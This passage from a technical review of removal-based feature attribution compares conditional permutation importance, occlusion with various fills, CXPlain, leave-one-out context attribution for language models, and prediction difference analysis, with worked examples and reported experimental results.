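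The comparison never uses the real debt, so the result is not strictly a removal score. But this lets the test use the same cases that trained the model, while the methods of Watson and Wright and of Blesch and colleagues need held-out cases. That helps when data are scarce. In simulations with 300 cases and 50 features, the test was more powerful than a comparable one that had to set data aside.

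| Method | What one has to estimate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling within cells (Strobl and colleagues; Debeer and Strobl) | Which features to condition on | None: a score without a p-value |
| Conditional predictive impact (Watson and Wright) | The joint distribution of the features, well enough to make knockoffs | Valid p-values if the knockoffs are valid; the t-test also needs a large sample |
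| Adversarial random forest (Blesch and colleagues) | The joint distribution of the features | Valid p-values in large samples if the estimate is right |
| *Semi-knockoffs* | Two regressions per feature, with and without the target | Control of false positives at any sample size if both regressions are known exactly; with estimated ones, error bounds and a conjecture |

According to *Semi-knockoffs*, the t-tests behind the second and third methods are not valid. As a model comes to rely less on a useless feature, the differences in loss and their variance both shrink towards zero, and the normal approximation behind the t-test no longer holds. The simulations by Watson and Wright and by Blesch and colleagues still gave false-positive rates close to 5%. This is reassuring, but Watson and Wright's features followed a normal distribution, as their knockoff generator assumes, and real data may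 not.

### Coarse cells, and low scores for features the model uses

Shuffling within cells only approximates conditional removal. Suppose two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9. A perfect conditional method would preserve this correlation, and ordinary shuffling would reduce it to zero. Dividing the cases into two cells at the median of the second feature and shuffling the first within each cell reduces the correlation to 0.57. With four cells containing equal numbers of cases, it falls to 0.77. Some shuffled cases will therefore still be unlike any real ones. Zhu and Apley (2025) point out in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that conditioning on many features makes this worse, because the cells must be wide to contain enough cases to shuffle.

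Strobl and colleagues expected the number of features to be manageable because each tree uses only some of them and different trees condition on different combinations. A finer grid would preserve more of the correlation, but values can't be permuted within cells that contain a single case, such as those Debeer and Strobl describe. Generating replacements from a model avoids the need for matching cases, but the model's settings involve a similar trade-off. When Blesch and colleagues used very small groups, the replacements varied little and the test missed more real effects. With large groups, the test produced slightly too many false positives.

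Zhu and Apley consider another problem at least as serious, and better cells would not solve it. They take the model

$$f(x) = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_3 x_3$$

where every feature has a variance of 1, $X_1$ and $X_2$ have correlation $\rho$, and $X_3$ is independent of both. Once $X_2$ is known, the variance of $X_1$ is only $1 - \rho^2$, so its replacements stay close to the original value. Its conditional importance is proportional to

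$$\beta_1^2(1 - \rho^2)$$

If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are 1, $\beta_3$ is 0.5 and $\rho$ is 0.9, then $X_1$ gets 0.19 and $X_3$ gets 0.25, although a one-unit change in $X_1$ moves the prediction twice as far. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ approach zero, much as refitting a linear model without one of two near-duplicate features hardly raises its error. This could mislead someone who plans to control $X_1$ and $X_2$ separately, because the correlation that made $X_1$ look unimportant would no longer hold. Zhu and Apley's own measure adds up the changes in the prediction as a feature moves in small steps through regions that contain data.

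Defenders of conditional scores reply that a low score is correct when the question is what a feature adds. Debeer and Strobl would take this view when choosing which of two new screening tests to add to an established one. The proponents of the conditional score accept in a letter to the editor, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, that a high ordinary score for a merely correlated feature is "not outright wrong", because there are different concepts of importance.

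Ewald and colleagues show that if the replacements come from the true conditional distribution, a non-zero conditional score implies that the feature and the target are associated given all the other features, even if the model is poor. A non-zero ordinary score implies an unconditional association between the feature and the target only if the feature is independent of the others given the target, which is rarely realistic. With either method, a score of zero doesn't rule out an association, because even the best model under squared error would ignore a feature that affects the target's spread but not its average.

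This reply is convincing for a bank deciding whether to keep collecting debt figures, but it doesn't help a rejected applicant whose debt lowered the prediction, because the model used the figure whether or not income could have predicted it. Debeer and Strobl recommend computing the scores at several thresholds, including 1. If a feature scores highly at a threshold of 1 and much lower at 0.95, other features probably carry much of the same information.

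## Occlusion in images and text, from 2013

The permutation methods score a feature over a whole dataset, while occlusion scores part of a single input. Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion in 2013 to find out whether a network that correctly labels a photograph recognises the object itself or relies on the surroundings. A network that has learned to associate boats with water, for instance, could label most photographs of boats correctly without recognising a boat.

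Their classifier was a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image, then slides more filters over the results for several layers. Each filter produces a *feature map*, which records how strongly its pattern appears at each place. ("Feature" here means a pattern inside the network, not an input.) They trained the network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

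### Sliding a grey square over a photograph

The experiment goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the intact photograph and find the feature map in layer 5 with the strongest response.
2. Cover part of the photograph with a grey square and run the network again.
3. Record the probability of the correct class, the total activity in the chosen feature map, and the most probable label.
4. Move the square and repeat until it has covered every part of the photograph.

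Plotting each quantity against the position of the square gives three maps. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face. The top label stayed the same for most positions, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the face and left the ball visible.

The maps sometimes differed. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to the text on the car, while the probability depended most on the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest feature map responded to faces, while the probability depended most on a dog. The classifier combines many feature maps, so a strong response in one doesn't show that the prediction depends on that feature map.

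Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates the object. Their three examples support this but cannot show how often it happens. Covering a single square is also a weak test of whether the network uses the surroundings, because if grass helps it to recognise dogs, covering one patch leaves plenty more in view.

They also covered the same part of the face in photographs of five dogs and compared how the activity inside the network changed. At layer 5, the changes were more consistent across dogs when the square hid an eye or the nose (0.067 to 0.079 on their measure, where lower means more consistent) than when it hid a random part (0.107). This suggests that the network treats one dog's eye much like another's, although it was not explicitly trained to recognize eyes. At layer 7, the difference between these features and random parts had almost disappeared.

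### Patch size and stride

The number of runs depends on the width of the image $W$, the width of the patch $p$ and the stride $s$, which is how far the patch moves each time. For a square image it is

$$\left(\left\lfloor \frac{W - p}{s} \right\rfloor + 1\right)^2$$

plus one run on the intact image. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, used a 29-pixel patch and a stride of 3 on images 224 pixels wide. The patch then has (224 − 29)/3 + 1 = 66 positions in each direction, or 4,356 in all. The table shows how other settings would change this.

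| Patch width | Stride | Positions in each direction | Occluded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 | 196 | 38,416 |
| 29 | 3 | 66 | 4,356 |
| 29 | 29 | 7 | 49 |
| 5 | 3 | 74 | 5,476 |
| 53 | 3 | 58 | 3,364 |

A larger stride requires fewer runs but gives a coarser map. With a stride of 29, the map has only 49 cells, and the patch never covers a strip 21 pixels wide along two edges of the image.

Patch size has a larger effect on what the map shows. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, placed a tennis ball on a blank background and tried patches from 5 to 53 pixels wide. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, the maps for patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels were blank. Even the 29-pixel patch hides at most about 15% of the ball, and the network could still recognise it from the rest. This is the problem of correlated features again, since each part of the ball makes the others less necessary.

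When the ball was only 19 pixels wide, the marked region grew with the patch until it was much larger than the ball, because a 53-pixel patch hides the whole ball from any of 35 positions in each direction. No single patch size suits both balls, and with a real photograph the user may not know the size of the thing that matters.

Bansal and colleagues then compared maps for 1,735 photographs. The maps looked almost the same when the patch size changed from 53 pixels to 52 or 54. But when they used the maps to draw a box around the object, the error varied by about 10% of its average for two standard networks.

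### The fill colour is information

Suppose someone explains a network's output for a photograph of a black cat by covering parts of the image with a black patch. Over black fur, the patch barely changes the image, so the score is close to zero even if the network relies on the fur. A white patch in the same place could give a large score. A grey patch avoids this problem for the cat, but has it for grey things such as elephants and tarmac.

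The patch can also distort the prediction by adding a flat grey square with sharp edges, which is unlike most of what the training photographs contain, so the network has to extrapolate. Agarwal and Nguyen moved a 53-pixel grey patch across 1,000 photographs. When the patch lay outside the box around the object, it still changed the probability of the correct class by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for a patch of realistic generated background. As a result, the grey patch often produced high scores in a broad area around the object.

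Covering many places at once makes the effect much larger. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, hiding part of a freight car with a single grey patch lowered its probability from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out scattered parts of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. It is more likely that the grey areas disrupted the network's prediction than that the network recognises freight cars mainly by their background.

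*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studied this confusion by blacking out 16-pixel squares. As more squares disappeared, a standard convolutional network increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", whatever the photograph showed. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the network's predictions had little to do with the remaining content. Ordinary occlusion covers one patch at a time, so this should affect it less.

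Jain and colleagues also tried eight fill colours with LIME, which covers random groups of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. For the convolutional network, the most important regions under one colour matched those under another barely more than randomly chosen regions would. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) found that changing the fill can also change which explanation method ranks best in tests.

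### Blur, noise and generated fill-ins

Blurring avoids flat colours and sharp edges, and random pixels avoid a single arbitrary colour. Zhou and colleagues replaced the grey square with random pixels in 2014, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). Agarwal and Nguyen compared these fills on 1,000 photographs of birds by replacing everything inside the bird's outline and checking whether a classifier still gave the correct label.

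| Inside the outline | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| The original bird | 92.3% |
| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurring left the most information behind. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire photographs, the classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for guessing among 1,000 classes. Noise gave the lowest probability, but it isn't necessarily the best fill. The test can't show whether the classifier fails because the object is gone or because the noise itself disrupts its predictions.

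A generative model can instead fill the gap with content that fits the rest of the photograph. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used a stronger generator than Zintgraf and colleagues had. They searched for the smallest region of original pixels that would keep the class score high when the generator filled in everything else, which took about a minute per photograph. Less of the chosen region lay outside the object's bounding box with the strongest generator than with grey, blur or noise. But the method removes many pixels together, so it doesn't produce single-feature scores.

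Agarwal and Nguyen kept the sliding patch but used a generated fill. This made the maps more consistent across patch sizes on two of three similarity measures. It also reduced the error in locating objects from 41.9% to 38.95%, but drawing a box around the whole photograph gives an error of about 39%. Even with the more realistic fill, then, the sliding patch was not a good way to find objects.

Generated fills also share a problem with conditional permutation importance. When the patch covers part of a freight car, the generator can use the visible part to paint the rest back in. The prediction then barely changes, even if the network relies on the covered part. A generator can also make mistakes. When Agarwal and Nguyen gave theirs only a bird and had it fill in the background, it added feathers and beaks there. Their generator took 0.2 seconds to fill a 512-pixel image on one graphics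 card, so 4,356 fills would take about 15 minutes.

### Preparing the network for missing regions

Another approach is to train the network to handle covered regions. Jain and colleagues retrained their convolutional network on photographs with half of the squares removed at random. Its predictions then changed much less often when they covered more squares. But retraining produces a different model, and explanations of the new model may not apply to an old one that a hospital already uses.

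Vision transformers, a newer type of network, make retraining unnecessary. They process an image as a set of patches, so a user can leave some out without replacing them. In Jain and colleagues' tests, a transformer usually kept its original prediction even without large parts of the image, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. Leaving patches out avoids having to choose a fill colour, but it works only for models that can accept an incomplete set of patches.

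*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes a repair that needs less computation and works with existing models. It applies a linear correction to a network's class scores before they are turned into probabilities. In its experiments, this reduced the bias from missing regions, though some types of model may need more than a linear correction.

None of these changes solves the problem of the large tennis ball. A network that handles missing patches perfectly should recognise the ball when one small part is missing, so that part will still score close to zero.

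### CXPlain: learning to predict the scores

Occlusion repeats thousands of runs for every new photograph. Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, do this work in advance on a set of training examples and train a second model to predict the results. They start by masking each feature, or each group of neighbouring pixels, with zeros or the mean. They then measure the rise in the loss, $\Delta\varepsilon_i$, and divide it by the total to get each feature's share:

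$$\omega_i = \frac{\Delta\varepsilon_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \Delta\varepsilon_j}$$

The second model learns to predict the shares from the input alone. Training it on $N$ examples with $d$ features each requires $N(d + 1)$ runs of the original model, or 500,000 runs for 10,000 photographs divided into 49 patches each. Explaining a new photograph then takes one pass through the second model and does not require the correct label, which is needed to compute the loss directly.

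The shares discard the size of the effect. If masking three patches raises the loss by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the patches get shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. They would get the same shares if the increases were a hundred times smaller. A patch whose removal lowers the loss would get a negative share, so the shares work as proportions only if no removal lowers the loss.

Schwab and Karlen tested CXPlain on a network that distinguishes gorillas from zebras. On 100 photographs, masking the 30% of pixels that CXPlain ranked highest reduced the network's confidence more than masking the top 30% according to LIME. The test somewhat favours CXPlain because it measures the effect of masking, which CXPlain learns to predict. On images of the digits 3 and 8, CXPlain did about as well as the best alternative.

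The second model can make errors, so Schwab and Karlen train several copies on different random samples of the data and use the spread of their outputs to measure uncertainty. Even with five copies, the spread was correlated with the errors. But it doesn't show whether the fill colour was a bad choice, because all the copies learn from inputs masked with the same colour.

### Deleting words, sentences and documents

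In text, one can delete a word and close the gap instead of choosing a fill colour. The remaining text may still be odd or mean something else. For example, deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning.

Jiwei Li, Will Monroe and Dan Jurafsky published an early study of this kind, *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, in 2016. Schwab and Karlen cite it among the methods that remove part of an input and measure the change in a model's confidence. More recent work applies the idea to large language models, which often answer questions using documents that a search system retrieved. Users may want to know which sentence or document led to the answer.

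Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, call the score the *leave-one-out* attribution. For a question $Q$, a context $C$ made up of several passages, and an answer $R$ that the model has already given, passage $s_i$ scores

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

After each deletion, the method computes how probable the original answer would have been, without having the model write a new one. If deleting a sentence lowers that probability from 0.8 to 0.1, the sentence scores log 8, or about 2.1. A context of 200 sentences requires 201 runs, including one with the full context.

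Liu and colleagues reduce the computation in three main ways:

- They store intermediate results for the text before the deleted sentence, which is the same in both runs. This made the calculation about 1.6 times as fast.
- They score whole paragraphs first and examine individual sentences only in the highest-scoring ones.
- They use a smaller model from the same family to estimate the scores. On one dataset, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one.

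Combining these methods made the calculation more than 300 times as fast in some cases. The paragraph step assumes that a paragraph's score roughly equals the sum of its sentences' scores. Liu and colleagues checked this on one dataset and found a correlation of 0.97 between the two. But if a paragraph states the answer twice, each sentence can score close to zero even though the paragraph scores highly.

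Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the scores of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a prompt without deleting them one at a time. For an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, their algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

evaluations of the model, however long the prompt is. They also prove that no algorithm in their setting can do fundamentally better. A tenfold reduction in error takes slightly more than ten times as many evaluations. The guarantee depends on a stability assumption about how the model's output responds to changes in the input. Their experiments were consistent with this assumption, but they tested the algorithm only on a small retrieval task.

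### When the same fact appears twice

If two documents in the input contain the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, so both can score close to zero. Duplicate features in a table cause the same problem, and faster calculation doesn't fix it.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often the fact needed to answer a question appears more than once in long documents such as reports and financial filings. One report, for example, gives the same survey result in two charts and two sentences. In their main sample, about a fifth of the questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the location listed in the answer key.

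The deletion test used questions whose facts had copies elsewhere, and each model received six pages, including at least one copy. A grey box covered the listed location, or a marker replaced the text for the text-only model. A second step covered every known copy as well. The table counts only questions that the model had answered correctly with nothing covered.

| Model | Questions | Still correct with the listed location covered | Still correct with every known copy covered |
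|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

For 41% to 56% of these questions, covering the listed location left the answer correct, but covering all the copies made it wrong. Testing one location at a time would have missed the model's dependence on the fact. Covering random lines of the same total area had much less effect, so the loss of text alone does not explain the result. The samples are small, and some answers stayed correct because the fact was still visible in a figure or logo.

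Yuan and colleagues address this by automatically finding the copies of the fact and covering them together. This reduced the share of correct answers to between 32% and 38% for the three smaller models, although the search missed many of the copies. Covering the copies together shows that the answer depends on the fact, but it can't show which copy the model used.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, regard low scores for repeated text as desirable. They define a passage's importance as the information it adds about the output beyond the rest of the context, and prove that two exact duplicates both score zero. This prevents a repeated claim from looking like several independent pieces of evidence. In their own example, two people give a traveller the same correct directions. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues want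 the first person to get the credit and the second to get almost none, but their formula gives no credit to either.

The second source of a fact may also be the model's own memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether leave-one-out scores can distinguish sources a model used from sources it cited but didn't use. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen used source scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across six models, leave-one-out reached only 0.541 to 0.667. Removing the entire context raised this to between 0.619 and 0.751. That is still far from reliable, because a model that learned the fact in training can give the same answer without any documents.

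## Prediction difference analysis, 2008 and 2017

Prediction difference analysis (PredDiff) averages the model's predictions over many values that a feature might have had, rather than replacing the feature with one arbitrary value. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko introduced it in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008).

The method compares $p(c \mid x)$, the probability that a model gives to class $c$ when it has all the features, with $p(c \mid x_{-i})$, the probability when feature $i$ is unknown. There are three ways to make a feature unknown. Marking it as missing works for only a few models, such as a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies a separate term for each feature and can leave one out. Retraining the model without the feature takes too long when the features are pixels. Averaging the predictions over the feature's possible values works with any model that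 outputs probabilities, but ideally each value is weighted by its probability given the other features, which is very hard to estimate when there are many. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko therefore assumed that the feature is independent of the others, which reduces the method to marginal removal, where each value is weighted by how often it occurs in the data.

Suppose the bank records debt as low, medium or high, and an applicant with low debt has a predicted repayment probability of 0.90. The table's last column gives the model's prediction for the same applicant at each debt level.

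| Debt | Share of all applicants | Share of applicants with similar income, job and age | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 75% | 0.90 |
| Medium | 30% | 25% | 0.70 |
| High | 20% | 0% | 0.45 |

Under the independence assumption, the prediction without the debt figure is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.75.

### The weight of evidence

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko call the difference in log-odds the *weight of evidence*:

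$$WE_i = \log_2 \text{odds}(c \mid x) - \log_2 \text{odds}(c \mid x_{-i})$$

A probability of 0.90 gives odds of 0.90/0.10 = 9, and 0.75 gives odds of 3. Low debt therefore scores $\log_2 9 - \log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. A score of one bit means that knowing the feature doubled the odds.

If the same applicant had high debt, the prediction would be 0.45. The average would still be 0.75, because it doesn't depend on the applicant's own debt. The score would be −1.87 bits, so high debt counts as evidence against repayment.

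The odds are infinite when the probability is 1, and their logarithm is undefined when it is 0. The Laplace correction avoids both problems by replacing each probability $p$ with

$$\frac{pN + 1}{N + K}$$

where $N$ is the number of training cases and $K$ the number of classes. With 1,000 past applicants and two classes, a probability of 1 becomes 1001/1002, and no score can exceed about 20 bits.

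The R package *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models* includes the 2008 method under the name EXPLAIN. According to the package description, EXPLAIN is fast but might miss explanations "expressed redundantly in the model". Occlusion has the same weakness when a text states a fact twice. The package also includes IME, a slower method that samples from all subsets of the features.

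### From single values to image patches

The independence assumption suits images poorly. A pixel surrounded by blue sky is almost certainly blue, but the 2008 method would replace it with colours found at the same position in other photographs. Zintgraf and colleagues made the replacement depend on the surrounding pixels, which approximates the conditional removal described in later theory.

They assumed that a pixel depends mostly on its near neighbours, and that this relationship is the same everywhere in a photograph. One model of small patches can then supply replacements for the whole image. They used a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. If $a$ stands for the pixel values to replace and $b$ for the values around them, the replacements come from a normal distribution with

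$$\text{mean } \mu_a + \Sigma_{ab}\Sigma_{bb}^{-1}(b - \mu_b), \qquad \text{covariance } \Sigma_{aa} - \Sigma_{ab}\Sigma_{bb}^{-1}\Sigma_{ba}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the means and covariances of pixel values in ordinary patches. The mean is the best guess from the surroundings, and the covariance describes how much the replacements vary around it. In a clear sky, every replacement will look much like the original.

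Zintgraf and colleagues also expected a network to tolerate the loss of one pixel, so they removed square patches $k$ pixels wide. Their main setting was $k = 10$, with each patch inside a larger one of width $l = 14$. The 96 pixels in the border then serve to predict the 100 in the middle. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Select a 10-by-10 patch and a 14-by-14 patch that contains it.
2. Draw new values for the inner patch, given the border, and put them into a copy of the image.
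3. Run the classifier on the copy and record the probability of the chosen class.
4. Repeat the draw until there are ten probabilities, and average them.
5. Compute the weight of evidence and add it to a running total for each of the 100 pixels in the patch.
6. Move the patch by one pixel and start again, until it has been everywhere.
7. Divide each pixel's total by the number of patches that covered it.

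A pixel in the middle of the image gets the average score of the 100 patches that contain it, while a corner pixel gets the score of only one. This average doesn't measure the effect of removing the pixel alone. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) therefore treats removing one feature and removing a patch as separate versions of PredDiff, and describes the patch version as measuring a joint effect.

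Running the classifier takes most of the computing time. In an image 224 pixels wide, a 10-pixel patch has 224 − 10 + 1 = 215 positions in each direction, or 46,225 in all. Ten samples at each position require 462,250 runs. One image therefore took an average of 20 minutes for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG, three networks trained on ImageNet. Zintgraf and colleagues saw no significant difference with more than ten samples, so the obvious way to save time is to reduce the number of positions. Later researchers did this by dividing the image into *superpixels*, irregular regions of similar pixels. With 50 superpixels and ten samples each, an image needs only 500 runs.

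### Relevant and hard to predict

With the new sampling, a patch scores highly only if it affects the class prediction and is hard to infer from the neighbouring pixels. If it is easy to infer, the replacements resemble the original and the prediction hardly changes, however much the network uses the patch.

In the loan example, 75% of applicants with a similar income, job and age have low debt and 25% have medium debt. Averaging the prediction over these debt levels gives 0.85 instead of 0.75, and the score of low debt falls from 1.58 bits to 0.67. It falls because low debt is more predictable from the applicant's other features, not because the model has changed.

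Zintgraf and colleagues regard this as an improvement, because predictable pixels are redundant. They expect a more sophisticated generator to reduce the scores of such pixels further. But a generator that can redraw any missing part of an object hides the network's reliance on that part, as generated fills do in occlusion. This effect is probably limited with the Gaussian model, which has only a two-pixel border to work from.

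### The 2017 experiments

Zintgraf and colleagues compared marginal and conditional sampling by explaining GoogLeNet's correct predictions for photographs of an ostrich and a saxophone. For marginal sampling, they copied patches from the same position in other photographs. The conditional maps concentrated more on the objects, while the marginal maps gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours.

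They tested different window sizes on AlexNet. To their surprise, removing even a single pixel had a measurable effect, but it was hard to tell which pixels counted for the class and which against it. Larger windows made this easier to see until the map became too blurred, and a width of ten pixels was a good compromise.

The sign of the score is useful when an image has features of several classes. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the face was evidence for "cockatoo" and parts of the body were evidence against it, most likely because GoogLeNet associated them with its second-ranked class, "white wolf". In a photograph of a hot-air balloon, VGG relied heavily on the basket, and its second-ranked class was "parachute". Zintgraf and colleagues presume that VGG had learned to distinguish the two by the square basket. They did not test this, for example by adding a basket to an image of a parachute.

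The 2017 paper also applied the method inside the network. It measured a patch's effect on a hidden unit as the plain difference between the unit's activation with the patch and its average activation without it, because an activation is not a probability. One feature map in the middle of GoogLeNet responded mostly to animals' eyes, and another mostly to the background.

The choice of layer also changes the explanation of a class. AlexNet's top three classes for one photograph were types of elephant. In the layer before the final probabilities, all three had similar maps, because the same parts of the animal supported each type. In the maps for the final probabilities, the ears distinguished the three types. These probabilities must add up to 1, so a patch that supports one type can lower the probability of another.

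The evidence for this is mostly visual. Zintgraf and colleagues took their main examples from a small set of images and added 34 randomly chosen ones, shown next to maps from a gradient-based method. They did not measure how accurately the scores describe the networks. A map that stays close to the object looks better, but it could be a worse explanation if the network uses the background.

Zintgraf and colleagues' medical example has the same limitation. They trained a logistic regression on brain scans from 70 people with HIV and 70 healthy people, and it classified 69.3% correctly in cross-validation, where guessing would give 50%. PredDiff produced a separate map for each person, whereas a map of the regression's weights is the same for everyone. The PredDiff scores were also less scattered, which is partly to be expected because the method averages over overlapping patches. Analysing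 one scan took about half an hour on an ordinary processor. Zintgraf and colleagues "claim no medical validity" for these results and note that clinical use would require a better classifier.

### Saturated classifiers

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, argue that PredDiff fails when several parts of an input are each enough for the prediction. They call such a classifier saturated. Their simplest example is a model that outputs the largest of three features, each of which is 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1, 0), the output is 1. Removing any one feature leaves the output at 1, because at least one of the first two is still there, so all three features score zero.

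They then removed parts of a photograph of two zebras, including a head, and ran five networks on the edited images. In all 15 cases, the probability of "zebra" changed by less than one percentage point.

These differences are in plain probabilities, which understate changes near certainty. Without the zebra's head, VGG's probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.9995 and DenseNet's from 0.9805 to 0.9711. As a weight of evidence, with the Laplace correction for ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs and 1,000 classes, each fall is about half a bit. That is still little for a zebra's head, and two of the other networks showed no change to four decimal places. Gu and Tresp also tried using the class scores before their conversion to probabilities, but this did not always remove the problem.

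Their *contextual* PredDiff removes everything except one patch. Let $f(x_i)$ be the prediction from patch $i$ alone. The rest of the image then has the relevance

$$R_{\setminus i} = f(x) - f(x_i)$$

and the method divides this equally among the other $d - 1$ patches. Each patch's score is the sum of the shares it receives:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_{\setminus j}$$

In the example, $f(x_1)$ and $f(x_2)$ are both 1, so $R_{\setminus 1}$ and $R_{\setminus 2}$ are 0. The third feature alone gives 0, so $R_{\setminus 3}$ is 1. The first two features each receive half of $R_{\setminus 3}$, and the third receives nothing.

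For images, Gu and Tresp cut out a patch, enlarge it to the size of a full image and classify it, rather than generating the missing surroundings. They run the model once per position and move the patch five pixels at a time. The original method, with ten samples per position, needs about 250 times as many runs. Explaining one VGG prediction took 43 seconds, compared with 87 minutes for the original method.

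They also covered the highest-scoring point of each map with a 9-pixel patch of a constant mean value and recorded the change in the log-odds. Over 1,000 images, the contextual maps produced a larger change than the original PredDiff or LIME. This is surprising because the test itself removes a single small patch, so it should favour a method that scores patches by removing them.

However, the equal division does not affect the ranking of the patches, which is the same as ranking them by $f(x_i)$, the class probability from the patch alone. Contextual PredDiff therefore measures whether a patch is sufficient for the prediction, while the original method measures whether it is necessary. A network that recognises a face from the arrangement of its parts might give every part a low probability on its own. Contextual PredDiff also requires a network that can recognise enlarged fragments, and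 Gu and Tresp advise against it for models trained on centred objects such as handwritten digits.

### Scores for pairs of features

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, keep the original removals and add a score for pairs. Let $\Delta_Y$ be the change in the prediction when feature $Y$ goes, $\Delta_Z$ the change when $Z$ goes, and $\Delta_{YZ}$ the change when both go. The *joint effect* is what the two single scores fail to explain:

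$$I_{YZ} = \Delta_{YZ} - \Delta_Y - \Delta_Z$$

They illustrate it with a model that outputs 1 if at least one of two features is 1, and 0 otherwise. All four combinations are equally common, so the average output is 0.75.

| Features | Output | Score of first | Score of second | Joint effect | Change when both go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
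| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.50 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

In the last row both features score zero, as in Gu and Tresp's example, but the joint effect shows that the output depends on the pair. Each feature can also be scored after averaging out the other, which Blücher and colleagues call a *shielded* effect. Both features then get +0.25 in that row.

An image of 50 superpixels has 1,225 pairs. To avoid scoring all of them, Blücher and colleagues pick a superpixel with a high score and measure its joint effect with each of the others, which takes 49 pairs. In photographs of birds, the strongest joint effects were between superpixels that also scored high individually. But starting from high scores would miss the case in the last row of the table, where both scores are zero. Pairs can also be too few. If three features are each sufficient, removing any two changes nothing,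 and only the effect of removing all three together reveals the dependence. A zebra has many more patches of stripes than that, so even larger groups may have to be removed together.

Blücher and colleagues propose calibration to address saturation. They divide a network's class scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. This makes small changes easier to see when the network is nearly certain. Calibration can't help when the class scores stay the same, as they must in the example with three features.

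They also prefer differences in log-probability to the weight of evidence. A fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.75 is then 0.26 bits instead of 1.58. They argue that two features that are independent within each class, given the remaining features, should have no joint effect. They show that log-probabilities meet this requirement when the replacements for the two features are drawn independently, while log-odds and plain probabilities generally do not. The result depends on drawing them independently. With only two classes and replacements from the true conditional distribution, the weight of evidence also gives a joint effect of zero, because Bayes' rule makes the log-odds of such features add up exactly.

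Blücher and colleagues also tested PredDiff quantitatively. They built a target from the squares of ten features and the products of 20 pairs of them, then added 15 irrelevant features. With ten runs of the model per score, a relevant feature outscored an irrelevant one 92% of the time under PredDiff and 57% of the time under sampled Shapley values. With 600 runs, the figures were 93% and 80%. Both methods were worse at identifying the relevant pairs, with PredDiff at 72% and sampled Shapley values at 56% after 600 runs. The target is a sum of simple terms, which suits a method that removes one or two features at a time.

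Like conditional permutation importance, conditional PredDiff gives perfectly correlated features scores near zero, while Shapley values divide the credit equally between them. Blücher and colleagues see the low scores as a sign of reliability, since any remaining score must come from the model and not from the correlation.

### Related methods in 2026

Recent work on medical images uses much better generators than the Gaussian model of 2017, but scores features differently. *Auditing Sybil* (2026), which examines the lung cancer risk model Sybil, combines generated replacements with a version of the Shapley value that also scores pairs of features.

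*Feature Attribution for Deep Learning Models through Total Variance Decomposition* (Jin, Zhu and Fletcher, 2026) scores a feature by the share of the variance in a model's decisions that the feature explains. Where real data are scarce, the method uses diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to produce examples with a given value of the feature. This reverses the approach of PredDiff, which varies the feature and keeps the rest of the image fixed.

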